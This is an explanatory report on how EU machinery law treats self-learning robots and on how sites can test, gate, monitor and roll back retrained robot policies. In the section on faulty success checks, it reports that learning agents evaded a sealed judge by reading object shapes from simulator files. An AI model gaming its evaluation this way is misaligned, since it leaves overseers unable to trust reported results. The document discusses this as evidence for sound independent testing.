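Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Machines in certain categories may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised for this work.

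### How the EU chooses which machines to list

The European Union lists a category of machinery in Annex I of the Regulation if the category presents a serious inherent risk. Article 6 bases this judgment on the probability and severity of harm, taking six criteria into account:

- the nature of the hazard, including under foreseeable misuse
- the severity of the harm and how reversible it is
- the number of people it could affect
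- how often and how long people are exposed
- whether people can avoid or limit the harm
- for safety components, how likely a failure is to have serious consequences

Severity, exposure and avoidance also determine the four task classes. The number of people affected isn't a factor, so a crate that could land on one foot is classed the same as a shelf that could fall on five people. But the Regulation applies its criteria to whole categories of machinery, not to a robot's tasks or individual changes.

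A product category with a serious inherent risk goes into Part A of Annex I if it meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards (standards the EU recognises as a way to meet the law), repeated serious accidents of a similar kind, or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Products in Part A always need a notified body. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

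Neither part lists robot arms. Part B has 19 entries, including chainsaws, metal presses and devices that detect people. Part A has six, four of which are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

According to the preamble of the EU Regulation, self-evolving safety systems might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm, regardless of how people use the machine, because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. This reasoning is sensible for a new technology, because problems would take years to appear in accident statistics.

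### The function matters, not the injury

The learned policy that moves the blade in task D performs no safety function, because its job is to cut, not to reduce a risk. The manufacturer can therefore assess the robot without a notified body. But a notified body would have to assess a self-evolving detector that stops the arms when someone enters the towel room, even though the robot is only folding towels.

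It makes sense to be strict about the detector because people rely on it when something else has already gone wrong, and it may give no warning before it misses someone. The blade policy also has to meet the law's safety requirements, including those on guarding moving parts, and an open blade beside a worker would probably fail them. But no independent body has to check the policy against those requirements before the robot goes on sale. The absence of a notified body is therefore not evidence that a task is safe, and a site still needs its own task classes.

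A policy can also gain a safety function from how its manufacturer uses it. If the risk assessment relies on the policy having learned to slow the robot near people, the policy is reducing a risk, and Part A may apply. A fixed speed limit would avoid this problem and protect people better.

For products in Part A, manufacturers can choose to have the notified body examine the product's design as a type, assess their full quality system, or verify an individual unit. If a self-evolving safety system is built into a robot, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. If a robot manufacturer buys a detector that an outside body has already assessed, building it into the robot does not by itself require a second assessment.

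### Rules for machines that keep learning

Several of the Regulation's safety requirements concern learning, and some apply to any self-evolving control system, including the towel policy. A manufacturer has to meet these even if no notified body is involved.

As in the earlier proposal, the risk assessment must cover hazards foreseeable from how the machine is intended to evolve. If the manufacturer expects the robot to learn faster folds, it has to assess the fastest fold it intends to allow as well as the one the robot knows on delivery. According to the preamble, the assessment should also address software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale.

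The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of this assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. The refusals in the review table are stricter, because they stop the learning system from changing a fixed limit at all. Under the Regulation, someone has to judge whether a particular change could be hazardous. Raising the speed limit for the cup from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s clearly could be, because the force on the chest would exceed the contact limit.

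A self-evolving control system must not make the robot act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement space with monitored planes, but the task is harder to define. For example, "folding towels" excludes shirts, while "handling laundry" includes them and perhaps the iron. The Regulation does not limit how broadly a manufacturer may define a task, but a broad definition means more hazards to assess, which should discourage manufacturers from writing "household work". Robots that factory staff can teach new jobs, like those of Reimagine Robotics, will probably need fairly broad definitions.

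It must also be possible to correct the robot at any time to keep it inherently safe. A further requirement for all machines is that nothing they hold may fall or be ejected. The manufacturer therefore has to prevent the most dangerous event in task C whether or not the robot learns.

The Regulation sets two periods for keeping records:

| Record | Period | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | A new version of the person detector |
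| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | What the detector registered before it stopped the arm |

Both records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine meets the safety requirements, so they may not help a site find out why a crate fell. The robot must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software, which would include a new towel policy, but the requirement sets no period for keeping that evidence. To trace a dropped crate to a round of training two years earlier, the site may need its own records of the policy and its training data.

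### When a change creates a new manufacturer

If a company makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, it takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. It has to assess the modified machine again and declare that it conforms. The definition has five conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

1. The change is physical or digital.
2. It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
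3. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
4. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
5. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Any change a robot learns on site meets the first two conditions. The third exempts many of these changes, because the manufacturer of a learning robot has planned for it to learn. It is unclear how specific the plan must be. A manufacturer might write that its robot can learn any movement, and then treat every learned change as planned.

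This would be risky for the manufacturer, because its risk assessment should cover planned changes. If one of them makes the robot unsafe, the manufacturer may have to correct, withdraw or recall it. The exemption resembles the FDA's advance plans for changes to medical software, but no authority has to approve the manufacturer's plan unless the product needs a notified body for another reason.

Under the fifth condition, many dangerous changes don't count as substantial modifications. Suppose a policy learns to bring the cup past the person's face. The risk has increased, but the site can restore the old policy without adding a guard, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. Letting it through would still be a serious failure of the site's review.

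The Regulation makes an exception for people who modify a machine for their own non-professional use, so someone who teaches their household robot to cook does not become its manufacturer. Importers and distributors, however, take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if they add no guard.

Only a person or an organisation can become a manufacturer, but the Regulation does not specify whether the site or the original manufacturer has carried out the modification when a robot revises its own policy overnight. If the manufacturer planned for this kind of learning, the third condition already excludes the change. Otherwise, the site and the manufacturer can agree by contract who checks the changes, though the contract may not settle who is legally responsible.

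### The towel fold and a person detector

The faster fold is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned for and assessed towel folds at 0.8 m/s. Otherwise, whether it counts as one depends on how engineers built the robot.

With separate modules and separate scaling, the update affects only task A. If the door's power cut works at the arm's top speed, the update doesn't create a new hazard and probably doesn't increase any existing risk, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition.

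With shared weights, the crate may also move faster and could land beyond its barrier if it slips. This meets the fourth condition, and the fifth then depends on the remedy:

| Remedy | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the policy to lift more slowly | Probably not, because no new protection is needed |
| Move the barrier further out | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |
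| Add a laser scanner that slows the arms when someone approaches | Probably, because the scanner has to control the arms through the safety system |
| Add weight to the base because the faster lift makes it rock | Probably, because the robot needs an extra measure for stability |

The legal consequences of a learned change can thus depend on how the site makes it safe. This could discourage a site from adding a scanner even where a scanner would protect people best. But a badly connected scanner can interfere with other safety functions, which is a reason to require a new assessment when someone alters the safety system.

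A learned person detector is a clearer case. Suppose the site replaces the barrier around the crate with a camera system that stops the arms when someone comes near. The manufacturer did not plan this change. The risk rises because the detector may miss someone, and the detector's stop signal has to pass through the safety control system. The site has therefore made a substantial modification and takes on a manufacturer's duties.

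If the detector keeps learning, the site also needs a notified body's assessment, unless the detector already passed an outside assessment as a separate product. Even then, the site has to check that the detector and arm work together safely, including whether the arm can stop in time. The detector must not learn to ignore faint or partly hidden figures, because that could leave people unprotected.

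### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The two entries for learning systems in Part A apply only if a system is self-evolving, a term the Regulation does not define. A detector that trains itself on new images every night clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a detector qualifies if its manufacturer trains it and freezes its weights before sale. According to the testing company Intertek (2025), most machine learning models work this way, and only a small subset of AI applications update their parameters during operation.

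On a narrow reading, a frozen model is not self-evolving because its behaviour no longer changes. The preamble supports this reading by excluding software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment. The Regulation's references to a learning phase and to evolution after sale also describe continually changing systems better than frozen ones.

On a broad reading, it is enough that the system learned its behaviour. Intertek argues for a version of this reading that it calls capability-based. The law firm Gowling WLG takes a similar view in *UK machinery legislation*, which states that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. Intertek has a commercial interest in more testing, but there are good arguments for its reading. The preamble excludes software that cannot learn and that people have programmed only to carry out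 certain automated functions. A frozen neural network cannot learn, but arguably people have not programmed it in this sense, since nobody wrote its rules for recognising a person. Freezing the network also does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data, which are two of the reasons for requiring outside assessment.

The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and the broad one closer to the purpose of the rule. Neither clearly fits a detector that the manufacturer retrains at its headquarters and sends out as a frozen update every month, because the detector's behaviour evolves but the manufacturer makes the changes.

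The dispute may matter less for detectors that companies sell separately. Devices that detect people are already in Part B, so their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Existing standards cover the new AI requirements only partly, so even a frozen detector may need outside assessment. The dispute matters more for a frozen detector that a robot manufacturer develops and builds into its own robot. On the narrow reading, that detector is not in Part A, and it may not be in Part B either, because it is not a separate product.

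The European Commission has not settled the question. Its guidance on AI was still pending in April, according to draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), where the Commission also confirmed that its guide to the Machinery Regulation will not be binding. The *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), from the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group that is drafting the guide, describes a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and slow progress on substantial modification.

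The expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibrations and overhead power lines. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. IBF Solutions also reports that several manufacturers' associations, including those for machine tools and construction equipment, have asked for the two Part A entries on self-evolving systems to apply later.

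Until there is guidance, a cautious manufacturer can treat a frozen safety system as self-evolving. This may mean paying for an unnecessary assessment, but wrongly treating the system as not self-evolving could force the manufacturer to withdraw robots it has already sold.

### What changed between this law and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also regulates AI in products, so a manufacturer of a learning robot could have faced two overlapping sets of requirements. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, largely removes this overlap for machinery. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

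The new law moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but most of its requirements for them no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet these requirements.

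Regulation 2026/1744 does not change the definition of substantial modification, the two entries for self-evolving systems or the date of 20 January 2027. It also leaves "self-evolving" undefined.

Under the AI Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second test is broader than the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety function. The blade policy in task D could qualify under this test because a faulty movement could cut the worker, even though the policy performs no safety function.

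But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the new law, treat products in both parts of the machinery list as meeting this condition. Under the draft, a Part B product can still be high-risk even if its manufacturer follows harmonised standards and avoids a notified body. A robot arm with a blade is dangerous but is in neither part, so its policy would not be high-risk under the AI Act.

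The dispute over frozen models therefore affects both whether a notified body is needed and whether the detector is high-risk. If a built-in, frozen detector is not self-evolving and the robot is not otherwise listed, the detector is probably not high-risk, so the additional requirements due by 2028 would not apply to it.

### The United States and China

The United States does not generally require government approval before a workplace robot is sold. OSHA regulates employers, who must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the main robot safety standards are voluntary. OSHA requires some electrical equipment to be tested by recognised laboratories, but mainly to prevent shocks and fires. An American warehouse could normally adopt the faster towel fold after its own review, though it might have to defend that decision if someone were injured.

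China requires certification for products on a government list, the CCC catalogue. Industrial robots have generally not been on it as a category, though manufacturers can voluntarily seek a separate China Robot certificate. The EU is therefore unusual in requiring outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions. For a learned policy that moves a blade, all three systems leave much of the checking to manufacturers and employers.

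### Standards for robots that must balance

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has been reviewing about 670 standards from the old Directive to decide whether they can support the same presumption under the new Regulation. It plans to restrict some of them where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A robot standard's listing under the Directive is therefore not enough to show that a learning robot complies with the Regulation.

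ISO is still developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids and other robots that need active control to stay upright. Some of the Regulation's requirements suit these robots poorly. A loss of power must not create a hazardous situation, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. The machine must also cut power to the motors concerned after a normal stop, unless it needs a powered stop to operate and something monitors and maintains that stop. A humanoid could use this exception to keep its balance, but its manufacturer would have to show that the balancing is reliable.

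Humanoids are not in Annex I, so a humanoid does not need a notified body just because there is no standard for it. But the Commission can add categories. If it finds that humanoids present a serious inherent risk while harmonised standards are still missing, they would meet the conditions for Part A, and every new model would need outside assessment, whether or not it learns.

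## Testing a changed policy before and after release

Every review of a learned change relies on tests, which catch frequent faults well but are a poor way to show that a serious injury is rare. For the most dangerous tasks, no site could run enough trials to show this.

### How many trials a rare harm takes

Suppose a new policy drops a crate with probability p on each lift and the lifts are independent. The chance of completing n lifts without a drop is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the drop rate is below p, a site needs enough clean lifts that a policy with exactly that drop rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of managing them:

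(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 11 years |

If the robot drops one crate during the test, the number of lifts needed to show a drop rate below 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. The site cannot restart the count after each drop, because almost any policy would then pass eventually. A good policy can also fail the 2,995-lift test. One that drops a crate only once in 10,000 lifts, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of at least one drop.

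The trials also have to resemble the robot's work. Lifting the same crate from the same shelf thousands of times shows little about how the robot will handle a crate that leans on another. The result applies only to the version tested, and a robot that learns every night would change several times before a 100-hour test finished.

The relevant figure for a safety function is its rate of dangerous failures per hour. A protective stop with a rate of 4.43 per 10 million hours would meet PL d. Engineers would need about 6.8 million hours of testing without a failure to confirm that the rate is below this figure, which would take more than 770 years on one robot. A thousand identical robots could accumulate those hours in nine months if nobody changed the stop in the meantime. Designers therefore calculate performance levels from the circuit's structure and the failure rates of its parts.

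Trials alone can support a change in class 1, where a fault would at worst cause a slight injury, and only rarely. In class 2, trials support a change in combination with a fixed limit. For example, a speed limit of 0.5 m/s keeps a blow from the cup slight, and 299 clean handovers show that the robot spills less than one cup in 100. At 200 cups a day, the robot could still spill about two lukewarm cups daily, but staff would notice quickly and could restore the old policy.

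Trials are not enough in class 3. If the robot lifts 100 crates a day, a drop rate of 1 in 1,000 means a dropped crate every ten days. If someone passes about every 20 minutes and is in range for five seconds, one drop in 240 would hit somebody. A site with ten such robots could expect about one injury a year, and it would need 100 hours of testing for each version to show that the risk was even that low. A barrier protects people better, and the evidence that it works stays valid when the policy changes. For the blade in class 4, the site would have to rule out much smaller probabilities, so no feasible number of trials would justify letting the robot cut alone.

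### Comparing the new policy with the old one

Researchers usually use a release gate to compare a new policy with the old one, which is easier than determining whether the new policy is safe. The new policy passes if its results are good enough.

In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one coding agent revise the prompts, tools and control rules that another agent used to operate a simulated robot arm. A revision replaced the current version only if it succeeded in more of the same fixed test cases. With 100 cases, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 51 to 67 percent over 30 rounds of revision. When the researchers accepted every revision instead, success on the training cases fell from 42 to 34 percent within ten rounds.

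The number of cases mattered as much as the rule. With 5, 10 and 20 cases, the final champions succeeded on only 47, 54 and 51 percent of the unfamiliar tasks, respectively. The champion from the ten-case run had reached 70 percent on its own test cases, so it had mostly adapted to those cases. With five cases, a single lucky grasp changes the score by 20 points. The underlying models stayed the same in these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about retrained policies.

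A gate can guard against lucky results by requiring a larger improvement. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a gate that accepts a new policy outright only if its gain is at least one and a half times the margin of error. If the old policy succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts, the new one must succeed in at least 39. A smaller gain leads to a further comparison on matched episodes. In simulation, this rule accepted about one false improvement per 1,000 runs.

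A method can avoid false improvements and still miss the best policy. In the one training run that Yu examined, taking the last version beat every method of selecting by test score, by 5.6 to 10 percentage points. The highest test score is often partly due to luck.

A gate can also be so strict that the robot stops learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) compared two gates on a simple simulated pushing task. One used only the range of possible scores to bound its uncertainty, and it admitted no updates, even with 2,000 episodes per stage. The other compared the old and new policies on matched cases, which requires less data when the policies rarely disagree, and it admitted 31.6 percent of updates. A robot that adopted every update while also training on replayed old data still learned better.

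This argument is reasonable for towel folding, where a bad update would crumple a few towels, so the gate there can be loose. It is weak for the crate task, because rejecting a good policy loses some speed, while accepting a bad one could break someone's foot. The strictness of the gate should therefore depend on the task class.

### A gate that works during deployment

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a check on policy updates for robots that learn while doing their assigned tasks. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model combines scripted movements with a learned policy and decides when to retrain the policy. After retraining, the robot tries the new policy for up to 25 episodes, with the old one as a fallback. It adopts the new policy only if task success has not fallen by more than ten percentage points,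 skills from earlier updates have not got much worse, and a language model's review of the records finds that the intended skills work.

On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP reached an average success rate of 73.8 percent. The same system reached 65.8 percent when it retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every result, and 64.8 percent when it never changed the policy. Robo-COP's gate rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. The gate alone does not explain the eight-point gain over the fixed schedule, because Robo-COP also chose better times to train.

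On three tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 38.3 to 50 percent. The whole gain came from one task, where successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20 attempts. On another, the gate rejected the new policy, so nothing changed. On the third, Robo-COP chose not to train. Forcing it to train on that task and skipping the gate cut success to half that of the unchanged system.

A site that looked only at the ten-task average would have missed that the robot got worse at some tasks. In the simulated task of taking bananas out of a bin, for example, the robot succeeded in 90 percent of tests with its original policy and in 72 percent after Robo-COP adopted an update.

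A window of 25 episodes is also short. A policy that fails once in 20 attempts has a 28 percent chance of completing it without a failure. Because the robot tries the new policy during real work, people may be nearby. Testing during real work is acceptable for folding towels in a locked room, but a policy for handling crates should pass its first trials in a closed aisle.

### Twelve planted faults

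In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gate can stop a policy that is known to be worse. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to insert a peg into a hole, using 13 rounds of reinforcement learning. They did this four times, each with a different random seed, which varies the chance events in training. Three times in each run, they replaced the newly trained version with one whose weights they had damaged with random noise. This produced twelve regressions, cases where a new version does worse than the one before it.

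The gate ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each and admitted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10 percent lower. It stopped all twelve regressions, but these were fairly easy to catch because Qin and colleagues had chosen enough noise to lower the reward by well over 10 percent. In the tests, the damaged versions lost between 16 and 36 percent.

The gate also refused 22.5 percent of the candidates without planted faults. The rate was zero in two runs and 40 and 50 percent in the other two. Some of the refused candidates may have been worse, since ordinary training can also damage a policy. The experiment could not distinguish them from good ones.

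Qin and colleagues then tried releasing every changed policy and relying on a detector to catch regressions. The detector restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15 percent below its recent level. It caught nine of the twelve regressions and raised no false alarms. The three it missed were all in one run, where the reward fell by 6, 9.5 and 13.4 percent, less than the threshold. In a follow-up with milder noise, it missed all of the smallest faults. A site needs a gate before release as well as a detector afterwards, because the detector can miss small faults and can react only once the robot has used the faulty policy.

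In the same project, the best success rate of a single training method ranged from 23 to 73 percent depending on the random seed, so one good run is poor evidence for a method. A test that stops at the first success can also miss later failures. When four policies took turns on a fixed schedule, they often inserted the peg and then pulled it out again. The peg was still in place at the end of only 2 percent of the episodes in which they had inserted it, compared with 73 percent for a single policy with the same total training.

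### A shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also built a shield, a program that checks each movement against limits on speed and space before the robot makes it. They sent the robot deliberately unsafe commands in 50 episodes per task, with and without the shield. On five single-arm tasks, the shield cut violations by 98 to 100 percent.

The shield did this mostly by keeping the robot still. The workspace had a keep-out zone in the middle, and the shield replaced 75 to 100 percent of all commands with a command not to move. The robot completed none of the six tasks with the shield on.

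The shield did not cause all of those failures. On five tasks, the robot had no successes without the shield either, and on four of these the policies were untrained. On the sixth, success fell from 2 percent to zero. The experiment is weak evidence about how much useful work a well-configured shield would prevent, but it clearly shows that a useless safeguard can look excellent when violations are the only measure.

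On that sixth task, which needed two arms, the shield cut violations by only 35 percent because it monitored just one arm. Qin and colleagues also found that their original code never gave the shield the arm's real position, so the shield checked a point where the arm never was. None of the quantities they had recorded would have revealed this error.

Engineers can catch such errors with little effort by first running a movement they know is safe and useful. If the shield blocks it, the configuration is wrong. They should then command a violation with each arm in turn, and report both completed tasks and prevented violations.

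### Measuring danger instead of success

All of these gates judge policies by completed tasks or reward. None measures how badly the robot could injure someone. A site that reviews changes by injury potential has to add its own measurements:

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force and pressure | Let the arm strike a test device at the likely points of contact | A faster arm, a heavier load, a new posture or a sharp corner |
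| Speed near people | Record the fastest point on both arms, the tool and the load whenever someone is in range | A policy that has come to depend on the speed monitor |
| Stops | Count the stops by each safety function per 1,000 repetitions | More frequent attempts to exceed a limit |
| Near misses | Count drops with nobody below and approaches closer than a set distance | Faults that have not yet hurt anyone |
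| Results for each task | Report the worst task and the worst runs as well as the average | A loss that gains elsewhere conceal |

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than injuries. If one dropped crate in 240 hits someone, the site can learn from an average of 239 harmless drops for every injury. But this ratio can change with the policy. A robot that starts carrying crates over the walkway may hit more people even if it drops fewer crates.

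Measurements also give more information than a pass or a fail. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a score called the satisfaction margin. It is positive if the robot met a requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. Suppose two cup policies never exceed the limit of 0.5 m/s in 59 handovers, but one peaks at 0.35 m/s and the other at 0.49 m/s. Both pass, but the second has a margin of only 0.01 m/s, so an update that makes it slightly faster could put it over the limit.

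Fewer stops may mean that the policy now moves the robot more gently, or that a sensor covered in dust is failing to trigger them. Staff can tell the difference by triggering each stop on purpose at the start of a shift.

The release gate can then use separate rules for usefulness and danger. It might allow a new cup policy to spill slightly more often during a trial, but reject it if it exceeds the contact limit in any run or triggers the speed monitor more often than the last version that people fully reviewed. If the gate combined everything into one score, a faster handover could offset a harder impact.

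### When the success check is wrong

Any count of successes depends on the check used to recognise them. SEAR's agents write robot programs and keep a library of skills and written memories between tasks. In the SEAR run that Luo and colleagues describe, 91 percent of the attempts that a faulty check passed were failures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *SEAR* that a wrong belief saved in the library is also passed on to later tasks.

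A person can find an error that large quickly. If nine in ten passes are wrong, someone who watches three random passes has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Rarer errors take longer. To show that fewer than 5 percent of passes are wrong, a person has to watch 59 and find no mistakes.

Checking each step separately can also miss failures of the whole task. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot learned to put tools away and succeeded in 176 of 202 late attempts. Of the 26 failures, 24 had passed the system's own check at every step.

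Combining checks that can fail in different ways helps. Robo-COP used one language model to check the program and its output, and another to check video frames. When the gripper closed on empty air instead of a coffee cup, the first model accepted the grasp and the second rejected it. Both can still miss a crack in the cup or a force that a camera cannot show.

Wan and colleagues find that success checks tend to be less trustworthy when they are cheaper, faster and easier to repeat. A robot that practises all night needs a cheap check, and a wrong result mostly wastes practice. Force measurements and human observers are worth paying for when deciding whether to release a changed policy.

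Wang and colleagues graded the final policies with a sealed judge, which ran them from starting positions the agents had never seen and ignored any success the policies reported. Agents still found ways around the seal, for instance by reading the shapes of objects from simulator files. On the real robot, policies also succeeded more often during practice than in scenes that people had arranged. A site should therefore have someone other than the learner choose and set up the final test scenes.

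Even a good set of test scenes gives less reliable results if the learner keeps using it to choose its next attempt. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers a statistical method for reusing a test set safely, but its guarantees hold only if the learner is told nothing except which versions the gate promoted.

### Releasing in stages

Software companies often give a new version to a few users before everyone else, a practice called a canary release. A robot site can do the same, in stages that expose people and equipment to increasing risk. Engineers could test a new crate policy on recorded data and in simulation, then with an empty crate in a closed aisle, and then with full crates there. One robot could then use the policy behind the barrier under supervision before the others receive it.

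Each stage tests something the previous one could not. Simulation is good for finding frequent failures, but it may miss a slippery handle. Testing with an empty crate reveals a poor grip without risking a heavy drop, but an empty crate does not slide or swing like a full one. The first supervised shift should include busy periods, because people behave in ways the earlier tests do not reproduce.

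Before each stage, the site should decide how many trials to run and what result would end them. Otherwise, testers may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. Two of Robo-COP's rules are worth copying. First, it can end a trial early if the new policy clearly keeps failing, but it never adopts a policy early. Second, if the robot has used the new policy in fewer than five episodes, Robo-COP discards the policy rather than treating missing evidence as a pass.

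A change's class determines how many stages it needs. A towel policy that affects nothing else can go straight from recorded data to the locked room. If a change can damage the milling machine, the robot should practise with a soft dummy workpiece before it loads a metal one.

### Monitoring and rollback

Testing continues after release because the robot will meet situations that the tests didn't cover. Monitoring requires a normal level and an alarm level for each measurement. If the cup policy normally triggers two speed stops per 1,000 handovers, it will average about 0.4 on a day with 200 cups. Four or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 days, so four is a reasonable alarm level.

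Daily alarms can miss a slow rise in the rate of stops because no single day may look unusual, so engineers should also compare each month with the period after the last full review. Monitoring also cannot make up for a missing safeguard against serious harm, because the first sign of a fault may be an injury such as a broken foot.

When an alarm sounds, the robot should reach a safe state before it changes policy, because switching in the middle of a lift could make it drop the crate. It also has to restore everything that belonged to the old version, including scaling, stored skills and success checks, because information left over from the new policy could mislead it. In Robo-COP, for example, the robot's memory may record advice such as "avoid the policy for grasping" while the robot tries a new policy. That advice would wrongly discourage the robot from using the old policy after it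 returns, so the system marks such entries as unverified instead of trusting or deleting them.

Staff should practise the rollback before they need it, so they know whether restoring the old crate policy takes one minute or several hours. The restored version needs a short test too, because the gripper pads may have worn since it last ran.

### Reclassing a task after an incident

Rollback deals with a faulty policy, but an incident may also show that the task was in the wrong class. Suppose a cleaner enters the towel room through a service hatch missing from the task description. The arms keep moving because only opening the main door cuts their power, but the cleaner steps back unhurt.

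The assumption that nobody is within reach was false, so task A belongs in class 3. Restoring an older towel policy would not help, because the current one did not cause the problem. The site should stop the task, keep the sensor records and software versions, and move the task to class 3 immediately. It can return to class 1 once opening the hatch also cuts the power and engineers have tested that it does.

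The site should also recheck changes it has already approved. Every update to towel folding since the robot arrived may have had only automatic tests, but class 3 requires an independent review. Until that review is finished, the robot should not fold towels in a room that people can enter.

A task must move to a higher class when an incident, even a near miss, shows that the harm could be worse than the class assumes, that people are in reach more often, or that they have less chance to escape. If a crate falls behind the barrier as the assessors expected, the class already accounts for it, and engineers should look for a fault in the policy or gripper. A year without injuries is not enough to lower a class, because it may only mean that nobody happened to be standing in the wrong place.

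### A test plan for the faster towel fold

The towel update raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. If the robot has separate modules with their own scaling, the update is in class 1 and needs only automatic tests, but engineers first have to renew the evidence for that class. They can use this plan:

| Stage | Test | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Feed images from tasks B to E to the old and new software, with the same random seeds | The commands are identical |
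| Power cut | Open the door 20 times while the arms move at 1.5 m/s, their top speed | The arms always stop before someone entering could reach them |
| Overnight trial | Fold 59 towels of different sizes in the locked room, starting from the same piles as the old policy | No torn towels, collisions or towels left on the heater, and at most three fewer good folds than the old policy |
| First week | Fold towels as usual, with daily counts of stops, tears and poor folds | The robot restores the old policy after two torn towels in one day |

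The overnight trial takes about two hours. It can show, with 95 percent confidence, that the new policy tears towels, collides or leaves a towel on the heater in fewer than one fold in 20. That is enough for this task because nobody is within the robot's reach and the loss from a mistake is one towel, but it would be far too weak for handling a crate.

The 20 door openings measure how far the arms travel, but not how reliably the power cut works, which the design of the circuit has to ensure. Engineers need to repeat the test only if they change the hardware or the brakes wear.

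If any command differs in the first stage, engineers should stop the plan and assign the update to the class of the most dangerous task it can affect.

If the weights are shared and the blade is locked away, the update is in class 3, so the site needs an independent reviewer and many more trials. The site might add 299 crate lifts in a closed aisle and 299 cup handovers to a test device. Together with the towel trials, these would take about 22 hours. Engineers would also release crates on purpose at the highest speed the robot can reach while carrying one. At 0.8 m/s, a barrier with 30 cm of clearance would fail this test even if the robot had never dropped a crate by accident.
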